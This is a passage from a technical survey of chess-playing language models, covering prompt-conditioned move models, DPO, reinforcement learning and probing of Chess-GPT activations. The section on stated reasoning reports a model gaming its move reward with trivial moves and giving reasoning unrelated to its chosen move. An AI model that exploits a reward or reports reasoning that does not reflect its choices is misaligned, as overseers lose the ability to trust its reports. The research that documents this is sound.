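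Badanin used two language models to write the first descriptions, Gemma-4-31B and Apertus-v1.5-70B. In an earlier screening, he had found Apertus's descriptions the most vivid of all the candidates', and when he read the first descriptions, he judged Apertus's to be as good as Gemma's. A program then checked every description for five kinds of false claim, such as a sacrifice in a game that had none. It found at least one in 16.5% of Apertus's descriptions and 4.6% of Gemma's.

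The effect on training was larger than one would expect from these error rates. For each language model, Badanin trained a separate move model on 1.75 million games described by that language model. He then measured each move model's right-minus-wrong gap in cross-entropy, which is more negative when the model makes more use of the text. On Gemma's descriptions, the gap was −0.061 for the model trained on Gemma's text but only −0.014 for the one trained on Apertus's. The Gemma-trained model made less use of Apertus's descriptions, with a gap of −0.015.

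The explanation is that Apertus described nearly every game as an attack with pawn pushes, trades and sacrifices, in different words each time. For an ideal predictor, a description $T$ lowers the average loss on the moves $M$ by their mutual information:

$$I(M;T) = H(M) - H(M \mid T)$$

Here $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about the moves without the description, and $H(M \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains with it. If the content of the text doesn't depend on the game, the two are equal and the text doesn't help predict the moves. Removing false claims does not solve this problem. Badanin added only the Apertus descriptions that passed the automatic check to Gemma's, and training the next model on the combined set did not measurably improve its accuracy.

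That next model was a much smaller labeller, Gemma-3-1B, which is about 70 times as fast as Gemma-4-31B. Describing all 30.1 million sides with the larger model would have taken about 1,100 hours on a machine with four GPUs, so Badanin had it describe 3 million and trained the smaller model on the results. A version trained on all of these descriptions copied their errors, and 4.5% of its own descriptions contradicted the card. He retrained it on only the 2.4 million sides whose five descriptions had all passed the check, and the rate fell to 0.5%. The small model's descriptions were at least as useful for predicting moves as Gemma-4-31B's.

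The 0.5% covers only the five kinds of claim the program can check. In a broader test, the card supported about 88% of the checkable claims made by Gemma-4-31B and about the same share of those made by an early version of the small labeller, so some of CHSM8's training text is still wrong.

### One vector for the whole text, or one for each word

CHSM8's pretrained network already contained cross-attention layers as unused placeholders. To connect the text, Badanin used them in the top six of its 12 layers, with a gate $g$ that starts at zero:

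$$x' = x + \tanh(g)\,\text{attn}(x,c)$$

Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the text has no effect at first, but training can open the gate. The text encoder, EmbeddingGemma, stays frozen, while all 12 layers of the move model continue to train. The learning rate for the text layers is 1,600 times that for the rest of the network, so most of the change happens in the new parts. The loss includes only the described player's moves. Badanin removed the description in 10% of cases so that the model would still work without one.

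In an earlier version, each description was a single "pooled" vector that summarised the whole text. This turned out to be a serious limitation. With only one vector to attend to, the softmax always gives it a weight of 1:

$$\text{attn}(x,c) = \frac{e^{q(x)\cdot k_1}}{e^{q(x)\cdot k_1}}\,v_1 = v_1$$

The chess position affects only the query $q(x)$, which cancels out. Each text layer therefore adds the same vector at every move of the game, much like a steering vector chosen by the description. If the description is of queenside castling followed by a pawn attack, the text layers can't give more weight to "castle" early in the game and to "pawns" later, as they could if the model attended to every word separately.

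The right-minus-wrong gaps show how much this matters:

| Comparison | Pooled vector | One vector per word or word part |
|---|---|---|
| First full training run and final model | −0.049 | −0.303 |
| Same encoder and 500,000 games | −0.050 | −0.097 |
| Opening requests in the same experiment | −0.006 | −0.070 |

The sixfold difference in the first row overstates the effect of attending to each word, because the final model also had a different encoder, better descriptions and other training settings. With the encoder and games held constant, attending to each word about doubled the gap. Requests about openings gained the most, probably because they depend on one or two exact words. In the same experiment, a pooled encoder with 4 billion parameters hardly improved on one with 0.6 billion.

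Pooling a prompt into a single vector can also lose the player's name. Badanin checked whether each prompt's nearest neighbour, written with a different template, named the same player. With the early version's encoder, the neighbour matched for 98% of prompts that contained little besides the name, but for only 53% of prompts in which the name was part of a longer description.

The wider gap comes partly from the right description improving predictions more. Compared with no description, it lowered the loss by 0.135 in the final model but only 0.025 in the pooled version.

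### What CHSM8 does when prompted

Badanin had the final model play 2,000 games against Stockfish under each of four prompts. These figures are for the model before preference optimisation, a later training stage that strengthened most of the effects. The last column gives the average under the other three prompts.

| Prompt | Behaviour counted | No prompt | This prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
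| Castle queenside and storm the king with pawns | Games with queenside castling | 13% | 89% | 13% |
| Trade queens as early as possible | Games with queens off by ply 40 | 21% | 53% | 21% |
| Push pawns aggressively and grab space | Pawn moves as a share of own moves | 25.1% | 29.0% | 25.9% |
| Attack the king at all costs | Checks as a share of own moves | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

The castling result is the clearest. In the games where the model castled, it castled queenside 97% of the time, compared with 39% for the pooled version under the same prompt. The model also partly followed the second half of the instruction, as pawn moves rose from 25.1% to 28.0% of its moves.

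The effects are also specific to the request. Each behaviour stayed close to its normal level when the prompt was about something else. This would be unlikely if any unusual text disrupted the model's play.

The prompt about a single decision, castling, had a much larger effect than the broad request to attack, although checks are only a rough measure of attacking play.

### Requests for weak play

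Instructing CHSM8 to "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose" did not measurably change its strength. The language model that encodes the prompt may have learned that a rating of 800 means weak chess, but CHSM8 had no examples that connected those words with weak moves, because every player described in the training data was rated at least 2200.

The model did play worse when the prompt named specific bad habits. In this test, its rating was 1794 without a prompt, 1637 when it was told to "bring your queen out early and push random pawns", and 1605 when it was told to move instantly and ignore every threat. Strong players sometimes bring out the queen early or make many pawn moves, so the training descriptions could teach the model what such phrases mean. A developer who wants the model to follow requests for a low rating would have to train it on games by low-rated players,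 which UniMaia's training data includes.

### The cost in playing strength

Learning to follow descriptions made CHSM8 weaker even when it was given no prompt. Its rating fell from 1837 after pretraining to 1792 after instruction training, somewhat more than measurement error would explain. The pooled version, which responded much less to text, had a rating of 1828. Badanin suggests that part of the network's capacity shifted from predicting good moves to following descriptions.

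The choice of games doesn't explain the loss, because further training on the same games without any text produced a model with a higher rating, 1890. That model was the base for Badanin's player fine-tunes. The two training runs aren't fully comparable, since the one without text used a learning rate 100 times as high for the move model.

The text layers add a constant even when there is no text. This constant drifted during early training runs, so he fixed it at its original value to protect unprompted play. But the rest of the move model was still learning, and changes there affect every game. A UniMaia user can recover the original Leela network exactly by switching off the side branch, whereas recovering CHSM8's original behaviour requires a separate copy of the pretrained weights.

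### Playing like a named person

CHSM8 was also trained on games by 99 top players, with each game paired with a prompt such as "play like Magnus Carlsen". In the pooled version, prompting with the right name was hardly better than prompting with a wrong one. Badanin then made these games a steady 6% of the training batches and let the model attend to each word of the prompt. In shorter experiments, a larger share of player games had strengthened the effect of names, but varying the wording of the prompts had made no measurable difference.

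Player names have a consistent but small effect on the final model's predictions. For 94 of the 99 players, the model had lower cross-entropy on the player's moves when given the right name than when given another player's name. But the right name raised move matching by only 1.5 percentage points, to 56.2%. That is only 0.4 points higher than the 55.8% matched in the same test by the base model for the player fine-tunes, which takes no text and so isn't told who is playing.

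The prompted model's move-matching accuracy was about one percentage point lower than that of the separate fine-tunes for the ten current players, but its cross-entropy was also slightly lower (2.957 versus 2.982). One prompted model can therefore replace ten fine-tuned ones with little loss of accuracy.

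## Refining behaviour with preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns only by imitating examples. CHSM8's supervised stage paired each game with its own description, so the training data contained no mismatched pairs. Preference optimisation adds comparisons between matched and mismatched pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own moves and a program scores them.

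### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of samples, one preferred and one rejected. It was developed for language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt. The older method first trains a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores this network gives the language model's answers. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

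It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which can also turn match results into playing strengths. If the preferred sample has the score $r^+$ and the rejected one $r^-$, the probability of the observed preference is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. DPO calculates these scores from the model itself. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a sample $y$ and a prompt $c$, the score is

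$$r(y,c) = \beta\,\Delta_\theta(y|c), \qquad \Delta_\theta(y|c) = \log \pi_\theta(y|c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|c)$$

A sample's score is positive if training has made it more probable. The loss is $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, which falls as the preferred sample gains probability relative to the rejected one.

This score follows from maximising reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|c)\,e^{r(y,c)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when both samples share a prompt.

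### Swapping the description instead of the game

DPO would normally need pairs of chess games and a judgment about which game in each pair better fits a description. Badanin avoided this by pairing the same human game $y$ with its own description $c^+$ in the preferred sample and with another game's description $c^-$ in the rejected sample. Because the moves are identical, only the description can explain the preference. The model doesn't have to generate any moves, and nobody has to judge them. However, the prompts differ, so the prompt term no longer cancels and the use of DPO's formula is not fully justified.

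The complete loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first part is the preference term. If $\Delta^+$ is the game's log-ratio under its own description and $\Delta^-$ its log-ratio under the other one, then

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big)$$

Badanin set $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose training has raised the probability of a game's moves under the right description, with a log-ratio of 0.5, and lowered it under the wrong one, with a log-ratio of −1.5. The difference is 2, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5 \times 2) = -\log 0.731 \approx 0.31$. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 0.69.

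The other two terms are anchors, each with a weight of 1. The first, $L_{\text{CE}}$, is the ordinary cross-entropy of the human's moves under the right description. The second, $L_{\text{KL}}$, sums the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over the game's positions, which measures how far the whole distribution over possible moves, under the right description, has shifted from the reference model's. If the reference model gives two moves 60% and 40% and the new model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.10.

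Without the anchors, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −5 and −7 give the same preference loss as 0.5 and −1.5, although the model predicts the game much worse under either description. Badanin saw this in early runs on the pooled version of CHSM8, where the cross-entropy anchor was too weak. The model learned to make a game unlikely under any wrong description, but cross-entropy under the right description also rose by 0.34, and the rating fell by 50 to 145 points. Raising the anchor's weight to 1 recovered 40 to 85 points under risky prompts, and the model followed those prompts almost as well as before.

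Badanin also tried training only the text layers. This changed castling and pawn play but not queen trades, which improved only when the rest of the move model was trained too.

### What 20 minutes of DPO changed

The released model trained for 20 minutes on one GPU, using about 560,000 games, or 2% of those available. Badanin then tested it in 2,000 games per prompt:

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
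|---|---|---|
| Queens off by ply 40, when asked to trade queens | 53.0% of games | 66.5% of games |
| Pawn moves, when asked to push pawns | 29.0% of own moves | 31.9% of own moves |
| Queenside castling, when asked for it | 97.3% of castling | 99.7% of castling |
| Rating without a prompt | 1792 | 1797 |
| Rating change when asked to attack at all costs | −40 | −150 |

The model also became more selective. Under the three prompts that don't mention queen trades, the share of games with an early trade fell from 21% to 14%. The rejected samples probably caused this, since they lower the probability of moves under descriptions that don't include them.

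DPO mostly taught CHSM8 which moves not to play. On validation games, cross-entropy rose from 3.09 to 3.60 under a wrong description and from 2.81 to 2.85 under the right one. The model therefore followed prompts more strongly but predicted human moves slightly less well, even with the right prompt.

DPO also made the model worse at playing like a named person. When the request gave the right name, move matching fell from 56.2% to 55.5%, probably because the preference pairs came only from style descriptions. The ratings of the separately fine-tuned player models dropped sharply after DPO, to between 1226 and 1374.

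### Obedience or bad play?

A model that sacrifices pieces on request should lose more games against Stockfish, so the drop of 150 points could be a sign of obedience. It could also mean that the prompt makes the model play badly. The ratings under the other prompts help to separate the two:

| Prompt | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1792 | 1797 |
| Trade queens as early as possible | 1827 | 1784 |
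| Push pawns aggressively | 1819 | 1742 |
| Castle queenside and storm the king | 1761 | 1717 |
| Attack the king at all costs | 1752 | 1647 |

DPO lowered the rating under all four prompts, each time by more than the uncertainty of about 30 points. Trading queens isn't reckless, so risky instructions can't fully explain the drops.

Some evidence suggests that the model was obeying the attack prompt. Its unprompted rating did not fall, so it had not forgotten how to play. Under the attack prompt, early queen trades fell from 14% to 8% of games, as expected of an attacking player. Badanin adds that players who sacrificed material in the training games won 53.8% of those games, so the model did not learn from the data to associate sacrifices with losing. A speculative sacrifice that works against a person may fail against an accurate engine.

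Other measures suggest bad play. Against Stockfish, DPO left checks and captures under the attack prompt almost unchanged, while average centipawn loss rose from 242 to 280. Checks did increase in games against another CHSM8 model, so using Stockfish as the opponent may have hidden some of the attacking play.

One variant of DPO applied the preference only to the 10–50% of moves whose probability depended most on the text. It matched the other variants on queen trades, pawn moves and castling but lost about 50 fewer points under the attack prompt. At least part of the usual loss was therefore not needed to make the model follow those other prompts. Counting sacrifices in the model's games and checking whether the loss shrinks against human opponents would help to settle the question.

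### Why more training did not help

Badanin also ran the same recipe on all 27 million games, which took two hours on eight GPUs. The resulting model was no better than the 20-minute one. Its rate of early queen trades under the matching prompt was only 58.7%, compared with 66.5% for the 20-minute model, while pawn moves and castling were about the same.

The longer run improved the model at the task set by the loss function. The share of games whose moves were more probable under their own description than under another game's rose from 89% to 93%. But the model's play stopped changing after about a quarter of the run, so further training made it better at telling descriptions apart but not at following them.

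Some of the short run's lead is probably luck, because that run was the best of about 70. Repeating it with a different random seed gave 64.8% early queen trades. Batch size may also matter, as the full run processed up to 2,048 games per step and the short run at most 128. In 20-minute tests, larger batches gave about 61%, and raising the learning rate to compensate did not help. These differences are only one or two standard errors, so the cause is unknown.

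### Guidance: strengthening a prompt without more training

A user can also exaggerate a prompt's effect while the model is playing. This method, called guidance, combines two sets of move probabilities:

$$\log p = \log p_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\text{ref}})$$

The result is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the best-known form of guidance, $p_\theta$ is the model's prediction with the prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its prediction without one. A weight of $w = 1$ gives the normal prompted model, and a higher weight strengthens the prompt's effect.

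Suppose a prompt raises the probability of a pawn move from 10% to 20% and lowers that of the only alternative from 90% to 80%. The pawn move's probability becomes 27% with $w = 1.5$ and 56% with $w = 3$. At $w = 3$, a program that always plays the most probable move would push the pawn, although the prompt alone would not have changed its choice.

Badanin applied guidance to the model from before DPO. A weight of $w = 1.5$ matched DPO's effect on style, but the model lost 209 rating points under the attack prompt, while the DPO variants tested in the same way lost between 91 and 185. DPO therefore preserved more playing strength for the same amount of style. With $w = 3$, pawn moves under the pawn prompt rose to 36.5% of all moves, compared with 31.9% for DPO, but the rating loss under the attack prompt grew to 417 points. Guidance is useful for trying out different amounts of style, since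 the user can change $w$ at any time.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining on human games

Reinforcement learning can reward a good move that nobody played, because the model tries moves of its own, whereas DPO only compares existing samples. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make chess transformers better at solving puzzles. They wanted to know how much the result depends on the earlier training.

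They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters in three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The models learned to predict moves in Lichess blitz and rapid games from 2022. The full dataset had 54 billion tokens, with four tokens per move, and covered ratings from 800 to 3000.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The models learned to write out possible continuations before answering, using 33,000 puzzles. These "reasoning traces" contain only chess moves, with no words. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model proposed the continuations, and a verifier such as Stockfish chose the best one as the answer.
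3. **Reinforcement learning.** The models practised on 62,300 puzzles. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was correct, and 0 otherwise.

The last stage used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each puzzle, the model makes eight attempts. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

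Training then makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the puzzle provides no signal about which attempt was better.

A model that never finds the right move therefore has little to learn from. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for language models that play chess. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and if the model misses the best one, a program removes the moves the model has already tried and prompts it again.

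Reinforcement learning also takes far more compute than DPO on recorded games. For a 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps took Shen and colleagues about 160 GPU-hours, while CHSM8's DPO run took a third of a GPU-hour.

### How pretraining limits the gains

Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from 36 pretrained models of four sizes, with 20 to 680 million parameters. They tested each model on new puzzles and measured pass@1, the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. Over the range they studied, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power $C$ spent on reinforcement learning:

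$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the result at a chosen amount of computing power $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Both depend on pretraining. The models that predicted human games best also tended to solve puzzles best after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and $R_{\text{ref}}$ was −0.93 at the lowest computing power and −0.99 at the highest. More reinforcement learning did not let poorly pretrained models catch up.

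Models with more pretraining data also improved faster. In the fitted formulas, ten times as much data added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

The clearest example comes from the smallest models in this comparison, in ten runs that used the same 20-million-parameter network with different amounts of pretraining. From the shape of each learning curve, Shen and colleagues estimated what share of puzzles the model would solve after unlimited reinforcement learning. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. They could not estimate ceilings for the larger models, because those runs ended before the curves flattened.

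Pretraining is the better use of a small computing budget, while a larger budget leaves more room for reinforcement learning. Among the best 20-million-parameter runs, the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In a similar experiment, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also achieved better results and improved faster after longer pretraining.

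### More than a lower temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model more confident in the moves it already prefers, by raising every move's probability to the same power and rescaling. Shen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a 50-million-parameter model. The best match, a power of 1.35 (equivalent to a temperature of 0.74), explained only 17% of the change in the model's policy.

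The effect of training depended on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. Training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, more often as the puzzles got harder.

Pass@1 rose with reinforcement learning at all four model sizes, but pass@16, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell. Part of the reason is that a model gains little from extra attempts when it puts more probability on a wrong answer.

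In their reasoning traces, the models considered more alternatives and more often chose the best one they had listed, but they still struggled to find long continuations.

Puzzle rewards favour the correct move, whether or not a person would play it. Shen and colleagues did not test how well their models predicted human moves afterwards, so the study is evidence about steering toward stronger tactics, not human-like play. Reinforcement learning for style would need a program to score the style, and models can exploit a badly designed score.

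### When the stated reasoning does not match the move

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) give an example of such exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, a general language model that receives the board as a text diagram and reasons in English. In one small run, they rewarded only the quality of the move. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 34% to 82%, but the share of trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn on the edge of the board, also rose from 4% to 55%, and the average quality of the legal moves fell.

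Their main experiment compared two kinds of supervised data. "Best Move" examples give a position and the engine's choice, with no explanation. "Best Line" examples give the next four to six plies of best play and the resulting change in evaluation. Both training sets also included some other chess data. After supervised training on 60 million tokens, each model went through the same reinforcement learning:

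| Result after reinforcement learning | Best Move | Best Line |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 98% | 93% |
| Average move quality (1 = best legal move, 0 = worst) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Best of five listed moves chosen | 60% | 57% |
| Reasoning quality before reinforcement learning (out of 10) | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning quality after reinforcement learning (out of 10) | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The Best Move model played slightly better, but its reasoning often had little to do with its move. In one case, it discussed moving the king to f2 and activating the rooks, then pushed a pawn from b2 to b3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful. They suggest that the model had learned to choose good moves directly but not to explain them, while the Best Line data taught a model how a game develops after each move. A third model, trained on Best Move data and then on Best Line data, played best,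 with a move quality of 0.83, and had a reasoning score of 4.8.

The advantage of Best Line data is less certain than it appears from these figures. In smaller runs with a quarter as much supervised data, reasoning quality also fell after Best Line training, from 4.2 to 2.4 without the extra data and from 4.7 to 3.1 with it. The scores average three ratings by another language model, only one of which measures faithfulness. That model's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two human experts, both from the research team.

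A high faithfulness score shows that the reasoning agrees with the move, but not that it influenced the choice. Researchers can test for influence by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. Shen and colleagues did this with their models before reinforcement learning, replacing the opponent's replies in the traces with the correct ones. The models then solved more puzzles, so the traces affected their moves, although the correct replies also revealed part of the solution.

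## Reading board state and player skill from a model's activations

Fine-tuning determines automatically which weights to change, but to edit activations, a researcher has to know which direction in the residual stream represents a pawn on c2 or a strong player, and at which layer. Researchers usually find this with a linear probe. A probe is too simple to compute the board state on its own, so it succeeds only if the network has already done most of that computation.

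### One probe for each square and layer

Karvonen trained linear probes on the two Chess-GPT models. For square $i$ and layer $l$, the probe is

$$P_{i,l} = \text{softmax}(A_l\, W_{i,l})$$

Here $A_l$ holds the 512 numbers in the residual stream after layer $l$, and $W_{i,l}$ is a learned matrix with 512 rows and 13 columns. The 13 outputs are the probabilities that the square is empty or holds one of each player's six piece types. Each column of $W_{i,l}$ is a direction in activation space, such as "my pawn on c2", which a researcher can add to or subtract from the activations to edit the model's representation of the board.

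Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that were not in Chess-GPT's training data and tested them on another 10,000. Chess-GPT's weights stayed frozen.

Karvonen labeled pieces "mine" and "yours", as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello. With black and white labels, Li and colleagues never got a linear probe's error below 20%, barely better than on an untrained network. Because a white piece is "mine" on White's turn and "yours" on Black's, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes for White's turns and another for Black's at each layer, for a total of 2,048 across the model's 16 layers.

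| Network | Squares classified correctly | Players classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The fair baseline is a probe on the network with random weights, rather than guessing among 13 classes, which would be right about 8% of the time. The probe on the random network gets three quarters of the squares right, largely because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. The gap between the trained and random networks is wider for individual pieces. For the opponent's knights, the F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false detections, is 0.99 for the trained 16-layer model and 0.47 for the random one.

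### Estimating the players' strength

Chess-GPT never received the players' ratings, but an estimate of their strength would help it predict their moves. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, which is unimpressive because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900. Within that range, a constant guess of 1725 is never wrong by more than 175 points. A probe on a random network had an average error of only 215 points.

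Karvonen therefore left out the middle of the range and had the probe decide whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe scored the 90.5% shown in the table, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The result is good evidence that Chess-GPT distinguishes weak players from strong ones, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a 1700-rated player from a 1900-rated one.

Of 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves, the probe also classified 99.4% as low-skill. This is consistent with an estimate of skill based on the quality of the moves so far, but the probe had only two possible labels and had to assign one of them even to games this unusual.

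### How often the whole board is right

An accuracy of 99.6% per square sounds nearly perfect, but one wrong square makes the whole position wrong. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards without any error would be

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

For the 8-layer model, the same calculation gives 56%.

The errors are probably not independent, because a probe that misses a move is likely to get two squares wrong, the one the piece left and the one it reached. An accuracy of 99.6% means an average of 0.26 wrong squares per board, so at most about 26% of boards can contain an error. If errors always came in pairs, 13% of boards would contain them. Karvonen did not report accuracy for whole boards, so the published figure implies only that at least about 74% of boards were entirely correct.

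Empty squares also inflate the average accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity trained similar probes on their own model, trained on 16 million Lichess games. The probes were right on 97% of all squares, but only 92% of those that held a piece or where the probe wrongly placed one. Accuracy on pieces fell as games went on, while the growing number of empty squares kept overall accuracy high.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, did measure whole positions, but in networks trained to output the position after every move. A prediction counted only if all 64 squares were right, along with the side to move, castling rights, possible en passant captures (a special pawn capture) and the move counters. They trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on 10 million human games. At the largest size, 35 to 43 million parameters, the results were:

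| Test games | Positions exactly right, across the four designs |
|---|---|
| Human games | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random legal moves, cut to the length of human games | 96.6–99.0% |
| Random legal moves, full length | 61% to about 80% |

A network about the size of Chess-GPT can therefore track nearly every position in human games if its training requires it. This doesn't show that a network trained only to predict moves does so.

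### Which layers to read

In the smaller Chess-GPT model, the board can be read most accurately at layer 6 of 8. The larger model spreads this computation over twice as many layers, reaching comparable accuracy only at layer 12 of 16, and ends up with a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen had expected an efficient network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

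Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 12-layer model. A probe on the input embeddings alone classified 78% of squares correctly. Accuracy rose to 90% at layer 3, peaked at 95% around layers 7 and 8, then fell to 93–94%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Karvonen's, partly because Davis and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the ends of games, when pieces are far from their starting squares.

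Player skill is easiest to read from the last layer of Chess-GPT. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and some candidate moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences the choice of move in the final layers. If so, the middle layers would be the natural place to edit the board, and the later layers the natural place to edit skill. The most readable layer is only a starting point for choosing where to edit, because an edit has to come early enough for later layers to use it.

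### The same position by different routes

The openings 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 lead to the same arrangement of pieces. To measure how similar the activations are after such different move orders, Davis and colleagues collected sets of move sequences that end in the same position and calculated the cosine similarity within each set. They expressed the result as an effect size:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean similarity within a set} - \text{mean similarity of random pairs}}{\text{standard deviation for random pairs}}$$

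It was 0.5 at the input, 5.1 at layer 7 and 7.6 at layer 12. By the middle of the network, activations for sequences that reach the same position are far more alike than those for random pairs, though not identical, so it is reasonable to use one edit in many games.

The comparison with random pairs is a lenient test, because two routes to the same position usually share most of their moves as well as the final board. A stricter control would compare them with sequences that share as many moves but lead to different positions. A chess model also shouldn't be completely path independent, because a king that moves and then returns to its original square can no longer castle, even though the pieces look the same.

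### Finding features without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for its training. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b)+b_e\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

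$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at a time, which should make each one easier to interpret.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on Chess-GPT's activations after layer 6. Some features responded to a knight on f3 and others to a rook attacking a queen anywhere on the board, but many only tracked the notation.

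To score the SAEs, they looked for features that detected a particular piece on a particular square and were right at least 95% of the time. They then used these features to rebuild the boards of 1,000 new games. The best SAE reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for an SAE trained on a random network. The best SAE's features clearly reflected structure that Chess-GPT had learned, but they missed some of the information that the probes recovered.

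Davis and colleagues got a similar result when they trained probes on SAE features instead of raw activations. The best probe classified 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% without the SAE. The researchers suspect that SAEs often combine unrelated parts of the board in one feature because this reduces reconstruction error. A linear probe is the better choice when the target is already known, such as which piece is on a square, while an SAE is more useful for discovering properties that nobody has listed.

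### The check symbol

PGN marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, since the position determines whether the king is under attack. Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, tested whether Karvonen's 8-layer model needs the sign. The work was a five-day student project at ARENA, an AI safety training programme.

Thirty SAE features had looked like perfect detectors of check. But when the plus sign that marks check was deleted from the text and the move was left unchanged, these features almost never became active, and the share of the model's moves that were legal fell from about 100% to 60%. The features had apparently depended more on the symbol than on the position of the pieces. A probe for check could also rely on the symbol and still score very well on ordinary games.

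Yet the model can recognise most checks from the moves alone. When Kutasov and Steinberg cut the text just before a plus sign, the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time. When they deleted the sign, the model also made more legal moves than they would expect if it were ignoring the check completely. The remaining failures may be partly because a missing plus sign reliably meant no check in the training games. Deleting it therefore gives the model false information, which conflicts with what it can infer from the moves.

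A later student team tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it on 10,000 games without plus signs. Yusuf, in *Checking out models*, reports these results for positions in check:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves with the plus sign | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Legal moves without it | 57.6% | 92.2% |
| Same move predicted with and without it | 43.2% | 63.0% |

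Yusuf concludes that fine-tuning forced the model to develop a new way of computing check from the position. But the model could already predict the plus sign that marks check, so fine-tuning may only have taught it to rely on a computation it already had. Probing the model for check before and after fine-tuning, on text without the sign, would help distinguish these explanations.

The same approach failed for "x", the capture symbol. Before fine-tuning, removing the symbol lowered the share of legal moves only from 99.1% to 89.6%. After fine-tuning on 10,000 games without it, the share was below 50% with or without the symbol. Yusuf suggests that "x" matters more to the structure of a move because it comes in the middle, or that the training setup was unsuitable.

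### Readable information that the model may not use

A model may not use everything a probe can read from its activations, and Balogh and Jelasity found signs of this at the last layer of their models. They calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the probe's reading of the board and the direction that would improve the next-token prediction, and found that the two were almost perpendicular.

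They also had an opponent choose the moves that most confused the probe. After 30 random opening moves per side, the Lichess model made an illegal move in 24.5% of games against this opponent, compared with 49.5% against one that moved at random.

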